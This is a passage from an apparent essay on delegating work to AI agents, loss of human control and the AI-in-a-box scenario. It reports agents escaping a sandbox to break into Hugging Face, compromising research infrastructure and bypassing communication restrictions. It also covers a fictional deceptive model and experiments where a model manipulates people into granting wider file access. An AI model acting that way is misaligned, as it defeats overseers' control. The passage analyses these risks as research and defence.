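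| Agents | Actions per hour | Share checked at 30 seconds each | Share checked at 10 seconds each | Irreversible actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100% | 100% | About 0.5 |
| 3 | 180 | 67% | 100% | About 1.4 |
| 10 | 600 | 20% | 60% | About 5 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 2% | 6% | 48 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 480 |

If each agent takes one action a minute and each check takes 30 seconds, one person can keep up with two agents. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) put agent use in the company's research organization at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At that level, checking every action would take each researcher an average of 93 minutes per hour. Many people outside the laboratories are also reaching the two-agent limit. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's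 coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

A person who checks an action can also miss what is wrong with it. Anthropic's testers noticed 13.6 percent of the dangerous actions they inspected. At that rate, a person with ten agents who inspects a fifth of their actions would catch about 3 percent of the dangerous ones. Speeding up to 10 seconds a check would triple the share of actions inspected, but the person would probably notice a smaller share of the dangerous ones among them.

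The last column is more encouraging, because a person who checked only the irreversible actions, at 30 seconds each, could oversee 250 agents. So the load is manageable if people can reliably pick out the few actions that matter, and if those actions are simple enough to judge in half a minute. A message to a customer may be that simple, but a redesign of the shop's database is not. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labor to become too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee. Sorting actions well helps people keep up with the speed and amount of work, but does little to make complex actions easier to judge.

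### How much people have delegated so far

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may be people finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

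Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that experienced users just stop paying attention. But experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run the code and see whether it works, so lawyers or doctors may not follow the same pattern.

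The longest stretches of work grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th-percentile turn went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, delegation could keep growing for some time even if AI stopped improving.

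OpenAI researchers now hand over work to agents that would take a person most of a day. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated in November that agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase is not a clean measure of ability, though it is still a good measure of how much work agents complete without human help.

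More than half of these tasks still failed or needed help. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of its agents' output. OpenAI has handed over much of the execution but little of the direction. This fits both the early part of a step-by-step handover and a stable division of labor, and the figures are not yet enough to tell which it is.

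### When a whole society delegates

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from companies to economies, cultures and states. Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems serve people reasonably well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Wages have made up around 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, so nobody has seen how a modern economy behaves when it doesn't depend on human labor.

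If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, the dependence on human workers fades. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. People could still vote for redistribution, but companies that had grown rich on AI could spend money to influence the vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that each system people might use to correct the others would weaken at the same time. In their milder outcome, people are wealthy but no longer direct the economy. In the harsher one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

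This argument does not depend on AI being misaligned in the usual sense. Even if every system did what its owner asked, people as a whole could still lose influence because the owners are competing with one another. A box would not prevent this, since no system is trying to escape. A perfectly honest oracle would not prevent it either if everyone had to follow its answers to stay in business.

The argument is strongest on the incentives and weakest on the claim that all the checks would fail together. Governments have often acted against the richest industries, and voters who are losing their incomes have good reason to demand that they do so again. Kulveit and colleagues rightly answer that past governments needed those voters' labor, but elections also gave voters power directly. We can only guess how much of that power would survive if their labor were no longer needed. *Gradual Disempowerment*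 also leaves unclear how quickly any of this would happen, which would greatly affect whether people could respond.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Wars, shortages or political resistance could interrupt that progress. The objection has some force against the complete disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which requires AI to replace people in nearly everything. It is weaker against the early stages, because existing models can already handle more autonomy than people give them.

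### Whether people can take it back

People can take back control they have handed over, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted Astra, its strongest model, and computing power used for work on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week.

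The reversal was quick because OpenAI had other AI systems to use instead. OpenAI reports that increased work on its other models made up for about 85 percent of that drop. Going back to people would have been much harder. EconoTimes reports that when OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but it suggests how large the loss would feel.

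Human alternatives can also disappear without anyone deciding to abolish them. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has ended its office hours. That was a sensible way to save time, and the people who gave the advice still work there. But Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and workers will stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. A company that stopped training accountants ten years ago can switch off its accounting agent in a minute, but it will need years to replace the agent with people.

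A shop owner can easily take back the freedom they gave an agent while they still know how to run the shop or can hire someone who does. Taking it back becomes hard once those skills are gone, and harder still when every competitor also depends on agents. Whether the difficulty increases gradually or reaches a tipping point is a separate question.

Some delegation doesn't need to be reversed, because the system has proved reliable. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's long division, and someone who did would make more mistakes than the calculator. Reliability is a good reason to stop checking when errors are independent, visible and easy to repair. It is a weaker reason when the system could make a treacherous turn like the one in Bostrom's story.

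Competition is a larger obstacle to reversal than any technical difficulty, because a company that gives up its agents alone puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share this view. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules the same weekend OpenAI published its September figures. A mandatory rule applies the same restriction to every competitor, much as the two-pilot rule does for airlines.

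### When the system advises on its own freedom

This account has not required persuasion so far. The shop owner relaxed the checks because they were tedious, and the agent never had to mention them. Manipulation becomes relevant when the system supplies the advice or evidence people use to decide how far to trust it.

An owner can give an agent influence over its own supervision in ordinary ways, such as by asking it whether it can safely run overnight or having it write the monthly report on its own mistakes. If the agent lists all its errors and correctly argues that human approval no longer catches any, that is rational persuasion, and the owner should probably relax the approval requirement. If it leaves out the three worst errors, it is manipulating the owner. The owner can tell these cases apart only with a record that the agent did not write.

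The gatekeeper in the original scenario knows that the system is trying to get out and can be on guard. An owner who reads a hundred helpful recommendations a week has no such warning, even though one of them may be to drop a check on the system. An honest system would sometimes recommend this too, because some checks are a waste of time.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, combines the handover with manipulation. A company, OpenBrain, gives more and more of its research to AI systems, until its staff can hardly follow the work. They then find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and has been deceiving them. The story has two endings. In one, the company's leaders fear losing their lead over China and keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 is so useful and persuasive that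 company leaders and officials give it ever more autonomy, and by the time it kills nearly everyone, it controls a robot economy that does not need people. In the other ending, the leaders slow down, shut Agent-4 off and build models whose reasoning they can inspect.

The story is more useful for showing the order in which things might go wrong than as a forecast, because it depends on many assumptions and each one makes the whole less likely. In both endings, the leaders have the same evidence from tests and other AI systems, so they do not have to take Agent-4's word for anything. In the ending where people lose control, the leaders carry on because they fear a competitor. Agent-5's persuasiveness matters later, when it advises people who have already handed over most of the work and can no longer check the advice themselves.

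## The view that the scenario misjudges intelligence and persuasion

Agent-5 gains power because it is cleverer than the people it advises. Some sceptics think the AI-in-a-box scenario goes wrong in moving from cleverness to power. Others doubt that a very capable system would want to get out, or that it could talk a determined person into releasing it.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), compares this outlook with *AI 2027* and explains why a middle ground between the two is hard to find.

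People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that intelligence does not bring power by itself, and that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. On their account, people would lose control if AI systems first became capable enough to gain a great deal of power and then used it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence have usually given up on preventing the first step, so they try to give powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first step. On the three scales introduced earlier, they would let capability rise but restrict freedom to act.

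Narayanan and Kapoor think the box is a poor picture of how to limit an AI system's power, because it suggests one gigantic mind behind one door. Engineers already limit the power of machines in more ordinary ways. Under the principle of least privilege, a program can reach only what its task requires, so an online shop's agent could issue refunds but not delete customer records. A circuit breaker halts a system when some measurement passes a limit, as new trading rules did after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on a person approving every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose to a less careful rival. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports the first expectation.

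*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that people needed intelligence to invent the technology. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire physicists. This is right about the long run, though a physicist locked in a cell has no power until somebody outside builds what the physicist designs. A boxed system is in the same position, and persuasion is one way for it to turn capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognize this, since they call control much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern." So their case for ordinary controls relies on claims about both persuasion and power.

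They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The reply calls this true by construction, because any improvement in AI also improves the team. It gives the example of chess, where Garry Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that a person and a computer together beat the strongest computer, although the person had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other fields. But speed does not explain AI's success at predicting the shapes of proteins or finding new mathematical proofs, so this premise looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

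A gatekeeper with a good AI assistant would still be harder to fool than one without. But if the gatekeeper can only defer to the assistant, the assistant effectively decides whether to open the box, and someone has to check whether the assistant can be trusted.

### What the sceptics revised in 2026

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor largely trusted companies to control their AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. The self-driving car market seemed to support this. The cautious Waymo led the market, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They granted that the market had worked less well for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. They also expected any system that took its instructions too literally to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

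In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. In one sense this fits the essay's prediction, because the agents failed an early test, but the break-in happened during that test.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a system goes on sale, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They still think that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control required no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now describe the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem, want companies to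 be liable for what their agents do, and call for urgent technical and policy measures. This is a considerable change, even if none of those measures is drastic by their standards.

They also think events have confirmed their claim that trouble with AI would show itself gradually. The agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is encouraging, but the public record contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so it will always make agents look worse at hiding than they are. Details of several more incidents came out only in the weeks before the essay appeared.

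Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that people will suddenly find themselves guarding a superintelligence, but hardly any reason to think that the guards would succeed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework only "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI better. The AI-in-a-box scenario usually starts after something like that has happened.

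### A machine with no wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) for Scientific American. Their four-step argument attacks the scenario's first assumption, that the system wants to get out.

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and it does not supply the goal.
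2. Humans and some other animals have a drive to dominate because it helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they did not need to develop such a drive.
4. So a very intelligent machine will not try to take over unless somebody builds it to.

LeCun's favorite example is the orangutan, one of the most intelligent animals. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, because they do not live in social hierarchies.

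Bostrom would accept the first step, which is where his own argument about paperclips starts. The fourth step doesn't follow, because a system may seek power as a means to some other goal. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, points out that even among animals, dominance is often a means of getting mates or food. LeCun and Zador themselves explain in their article that male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate.

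A system could escape its box without wanting power. In 1985 an orangutan called Ken Allen escaped several times from his enclosure at the San Diego Zoo and wandered about peacefully, looking at the other animals. Even if LeCun is right that orangutans don't seek power, a zoo still needs secure enclosures to keep them in.

The Hugging Face break-in is fairly direct evidence on this point. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who rejected the idea that the agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The break-in is therefore consistent with LeCun's claim that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, but it undermines his reassurance, because an ordinary task was enough to take agents out of their sandbox.

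LeCun also argues that a very capable machine would still run in "a data centre somewhere with an off switch," as 21st Century Chronicle reports. This has held up reasonably well for systems that run only on their developer's computers, and OpenAI shut down a service in July. It does not hold for models that anyone can download, because no single switch reaches all the copies. An off switch also helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time. LeCun added that if people realise a system is not safe, "you just don't build it." OpenAI instead responded in 2026 by adding restrictions and carrying on.

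The other reason is that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as LeCun put it in a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The claim about scaling alone is hard to test because developers have since combined larger models with tools and new kinds of training. But it is badly out of date as a reason not to worry about systems built on language models, which now find new mathematical proofs and complete software work that would take a person most of a day. These systems remain much weaker at some open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research.

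### Services in place of a single mind

Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman systems Vinge had rejected in 1993, later came to doubt that there had to be a superhuman mind to confine. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence modeled AI on an idealized human decision maker, which has its own goals and acts to achieve them. Real AI systems, which he calls services, come out of research and development and perform tasks for people. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. The kind of agent the scenario imagines, by contrast, pursues open-ended goals for as long as it runs.

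In Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), no single service has to be able to do everything. In a talk published as Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" is the counterpart of "general" in "artificial general intelligence." A collection that includes services for developing new services can grow to cover any task people want done. Agents would exist too, but *Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler describing them as one "class of service-providing products," which progress in AI does not depend on.

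Suppose a laboratory wants a new drug. One AI service summarizes the research, another proposes a thousand molecules, a third predicts which are poisonous, and a fourth drafts a plan for the trial. Each stops when it has delivered its result, and people decide what to pass on. No service needs a plan beyond its own part, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's Alice faces one machine that understands the whole project and may have plans for it. The laboratory can also have one service check another's work.

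The usual reply is that people will join the services into agents, for the economic reasons Branwen gave. Coding agents show how easily this can be done. Each call to the language model is a bounded service, since the model takes in text, returns text and stops. A program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its replies is an agent, much like the one a user could make out of Scientist AI, and its only bounds are those its user sets.

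Keeping separate systems apart may not be easy either. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that communicated with one another through an old wiki site, despite restrictions meant to stop them.

Drexler was right that agents are products, since companies sell the same model as a chatbot that waits for questions and as an agent that works for hours. But his picture of many specialized systems is less accurate now that one general model can translate a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test. His idea of AI as a set of services is most useful as advice. People who want help with a drug can choose to keep the steps separate, which would be slower but would leave them with much less need for a box.

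### Why a warned gatekeeper is a hard target

Even if a system tries to talk its way out, it may have trouble persuading people. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are much less gullible than most people think. If speakers could make listeners believe anything, listening would do people more harm than good, and natural selection would have favored those who didn't listen. Mercier therefore expects people to filter what they hear by comparing it with what they already believe and by asking whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them.

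Applied to the box, the argument goes as follows.

1. People discount what a speaker says when they know that the speaker gains from their believing it.
2. The gatekeeper knows that the system may gain from release, and expects it to ask.
3. Refusing takes no skill, since the gatekeeper need not find the flaw in an argument before rejecting its conclusion.
4. So a warned gatekeeper is about the hardest target that a persuader could have.

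Mercier also argues that persuaders cannot get around these defenses by exhausting or confusing people, because people who cannot think clearly tend to fall back on saying no. Brainwashing, for example, is less effective than its reputation suggests. Only 21 of several thousand American prisoners refused to go home after the Korean War, although the captors had controlled the prisoners' food, company and reading, which is far more control than a text channel allows.

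But Mercier's account also implies a way to persuade wary people. People who rejected everything would learn nothing from others, so their filters have to let good arguments and reliable speakers through. A system that has given correct answers for two years has the record that a sensible listener looks for. A good argument also passes the filter, and a gatekeeper who cannot understand the subject cannot easily tell a good argument from one that only looks good. Vigilance also depends on a warning, and unlike the gatekeeper, the shop owner who took an agent's routine advice had none.

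It is also uncertain whether defenses that evolved against human speakers would work against a much more persuasive one. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They made the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections. That prediction has not failed yet, but it may soon. *AI is not normal technology* reported that language models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20 percent behind the best human forecasters, with parity likely by the middle of 2027 if the trend continued.

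There is evidence against the general idea that people are near the limit of persuasion. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that, in a UK AI Security Institute study, leading models changed people's minds on policy more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and also raised more money for charity. The study doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which concerns acts against a person's own interest. They had already pointed out that people often give to charity without anyone persuading them, so a donation is weak evidence of whether someone would do something dangerous.

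But this exception may not protect the box. A gatekeeper whose child is ill might believe that releasing the system is very much in their interest, and the system could appeal to that belief without asking for any sacrifice.

Tadepalli also found no sign that AI's persuasive success in studies had carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise expects influence to be harder outside the laboratory. Both points support the sceptics on elections, but they help less with a gatekeeper, whose job is to read the AI's messages. Volunteers in a study also have to read the messages, though unlike the gatekeeper they have usually not promised to refuse.

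Even some people who worry about AI persuasion don't think current systems have passed the best humans. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) considers manipulation among the most important dangers of AI but puts today's systems "well within the human range," while thinking them reasonably likely to go well beyond it in the near future. Sceptics can still argue that nobody has seen a machine with the power over minds that the scenario assumes, but no longer that machines are worse at persuasion than trained people.

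### Decisions that no single person makes

In the game, one person decides in a single sitting whether to release the AI. Banks do not let one clerk approve a very large transfer alone, and a laboratory could likewise require several people to agree, make them wait, and let others read what the system had told them. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on existing controls of this kind, from financial rules to safety regulation, as layers of protection against misaligned AI.

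If three people must all agree, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of giving in after one conversation, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. But the system may be able to work on them one at a time. If each further conversation has the same 10 percent chance of success and a member who gives in stays persuaded, the chance that all three give in rises as the conversations continue.

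| Conversations with each member | Chance that a given member gives in | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% |

The rules for approval can prevent much of this. If each approval lapses at the end of the day, so that all three members must agree on the same day, the risk after 20 days is only about 2 percent, provided that members who changed their minds return to their earlier view. That condition is not entirely realistic, but a waiting period would have helped with a gatekeeper like SoundLogic, who regretted the release afterwards. Records also help, because a colleague who reads all the conversations may notice that the system has given each member a different reason, which no member could see alone.

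The members may also not be independent. If they all rely on a safety report that the system helped to write, one misleading page could persuade all three. A member who has already given in can also argue the system's case to the others, who may trust a colleague more than they trust the system.

Adding people makes a box safer only if each of them can block a release. If ten employees can each connect the system to the internet on their own, and each has a 1 percent chance of being talked into it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent. In real laboratories, a committee approves product launches, but many engineers can change the settings of a test. The argument from institutions applies to the committee, while Yudkowsky's "night janitor with a cellphone" is more like the engineers.

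The sceptics have changed their position most on whether laboratories have such safeguards, which is a question of fact. Kapoor and Narayanan now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to end their habit of moving fast and breaking things. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions an important source of stability but think they need serious reform. The agents that reached Hugging Face bypassed the people who could have refused them, so a larger committee would have made no difference unless it had also overseen security.

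## How far conversation can move a person

Unlike the agents that reached Hugging Face, the boxed system in the scenario can get out only by talking a person into releasing it. Mercier's account of human vigilance suggests that a forewarned gatekeeper would usually refuse, while Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find weaknesses that nobody knew about. At the end of 2024, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, it was still unclear whether language models could persuade people much better than other people can. Researchers have since tested this on thousands of volunteers, and the models have usually been more persuasive than people. But few of those volunteers had resolved to resist, as a gatekeeper must.

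### A model that asks for wider permissions

The closest laboratory parallel to a gatekeeper's choice is an experiment in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). In it, 120 people recruited online each made four decisions while chatting with an AI model. In two of the four, picked at random, the model had a hidden goal that went against the person's interests, and in the other two it helped honestly. The decisions were which of two candidates to hire, whether to choose a bold or a safe business strategy, which of three funds to invest in, and how to set up a coding agent to build a website.

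In the website task, the participant decides which files the agent may read and change. An honest agent asks for access that the job justifies, but the adversarial one tries to get access to the participant's whole home directory, which holds all their personal files. As in the AI-in-a-box scenario, a system asks a person for more freedom to act, and the person can refuse.

In 65.4 percent of cases across the four tasks, participants made the decision that the adversarial model promoted. This figure overstates the model's influence, because some participants would have made the same choice without talking to an AI. The size of the overstatement is unknown because every participant talked to one before deciding.

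Other participants made the same decisions with the help of a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private notes when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block or change the other model's messages, and it was the weaker of the two (Gemini 2.5 Flash against Gemini 3 Flash). Even so, the adversary's success rate fell to 30.4 percent. It fell by 39 percentage points in the website task, 45 in the investment task and 38 in the business task. The 19-point drop in the hiring task was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 30 adversarial conversations per task, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size.

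A success rate of 30.4 percent would still be far too high for containing an AI. If each conversation independently carried that risk, three conversations with a warden would be about as dangerous as one conversation without a warden. A real gatekeeper should do better than these participants, who had not promised to refuse and had little reason to think the model was working against them, but the study doesn't show how much better.

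But when the model was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. Whether the warden is worth using therefore depends on how many models are dishonest. If one conversation in a hundred is adversarial, then in 10,000 conversations the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. It would be worth using only if a bad decision in an adversarial conversation did more than about 24 times as much harm as a spoiled decision in an honest one. An online shop might reasonably do without it, but a gatekeeper who would lose a thousand times more by releasing a misaligned system than by holding back a safe one should want the warnings.

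False alarms did little damage in the website task. Participants who had a warden seldom refused an honest agent outright and usually offered it something narrower, such as a few specific files, as a careful gatekeeper should. False alarms did more harm in the hiring task, where the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates as an attempt to steer the choice.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, in which language models replaced the human participants. In one of the 14 simulated scenarios, a sandboxed AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access, which is almost exactly the AI-in-a-box scenario. But a language model played the operator, and the simulated participants predicted real people's behavior poorly. In most tasks, they followed the warden's advice against an adversary much more closely than humans did.

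The simulations are more useful for comparing wardens. Without a warden, adversaries succeeded 34.7 percent of the time. A warden no more capable than the model it was protecting cut this to 13.5 percent, and one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8 percent. This is encouraging because people guarding a superintelligence would have to rely on weaker, trusted systems. But the models in these tests were much closer to one another in ability than a warden would be to a superintelligence.

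Manipulative behavior may also be a poor warning sign for a warden to rely on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who talked to it about public policy, money or health. The model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A warden could therefore raise the alarm over an attempt that would have failed and miss a successful one that used few such cues.

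### What a warning is worth

A gatekeeper already has a simpler protection, which is knowing beforehand that the system may try to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) measured how much that knowledge helps. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may then present only one side.

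Without the notice, people's views moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the model was arguing. The notice cut that movement by 48 percent. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference, perhaps because they could work that out from the conversation. Training also seems to help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes learning through role-play how developers train language models, which lowered their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI.

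These results support Mercier's claim that people discount a speaker who they know has a motive, though about half of the effect survived the notice, so a warning doesn't seem to make people nearly immune. But the notice was the only reason these volunteers had to resist. Changing their minds about housing policy had no consequences for them, and many of these topics have good arguments on both sides, so moving a few points after hearing some of them may have been sensible. A gatekeeper, by contrast, has a standing instruction to refuse and a great deal to lose by ignoring it.

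### Models against people paid to persuade

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people did have something to lose. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers with a persuader knew only that it might be a person or an AI. The experiment had 1,242 participants, including the human persuaders.

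When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when a person argued for it. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55 percent when Claude argued for wrong answers and rose to 82 percent when it argued for right ones.

Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about one point with each question, while the humans' performance stayed steady. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline. Both models became less persuasive mainly when they argued for wrong answers. The rate at which quiz takers went along with Claude fell from 73 to 60 percent after they had stayed confident of a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one. Similar experiences with human persuaders made no significant difference.

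The quiz takers showed the vigilance Mercier describes, learning from experience that their adviser was unreliable. However, Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave them plenty of chances to catch it. Growing distrust of this kind would protect people against a system that lies often, but not against Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Ordinary volunteers may also be weak persuaders, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much better ones for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. This is the UK AI Security Institute study that Tadepalli described, and its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in their ratings compared with a chat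 about an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Average change in the persuader's direction, in points |
|---|---|
| Online volunteers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and prepared for hours, and the best could win £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people tested individually as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

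Many opponents became supporters, so the average change of 13 points does not just reflect weaker opposition. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. This is the best evidence so far that a conversation can change the mind of someone who starts on the other side. But these people had not necessarily resolved to keep opposing the proposal, and they did not know whether they were talking to a machine.

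Speed explains much of the AI's lead. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the models wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The designer of a box could impose the same limit, which would sacrifice far less of the system's usefulness than restricting it to a list of answers. This would remove the AI's advantage over human experts, but the AI would remain dangerous, because the slowed models still moved people by nearly 10 points.

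The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The volunteers had almost no sense of when their partner was making things up, so they could barely distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Checking claims against an independent record would therefore help a gatekeeper much more than relying on noticing that something is wrong.

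In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. The decision involved real money, though at most a pound and for a good cause.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation. Months would be a long time to wait for a gatekeeper's opinion to shift back, and the shift would help only if people could close the box again.

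### Persuasion without a model of the other person

The scenario assumes that the system understands its operator. An experiment with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, suggests that the system may not need to understand them very well. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set up a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the facts about the proposals and likes some of their effects more than others. The persuader knows all the facts and decides which to reveal.

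In the game, the target keeps its original choice if the persuader reveals nothing, and picks a proposal the persuader doesn't want if the persuader reveals everything. Revealing two particular facts makes the target switch to the persuader's choice, but which two depends on what the target knows and wants. In some games the persuader could see this information, and in others they had to ask for it or infer it.

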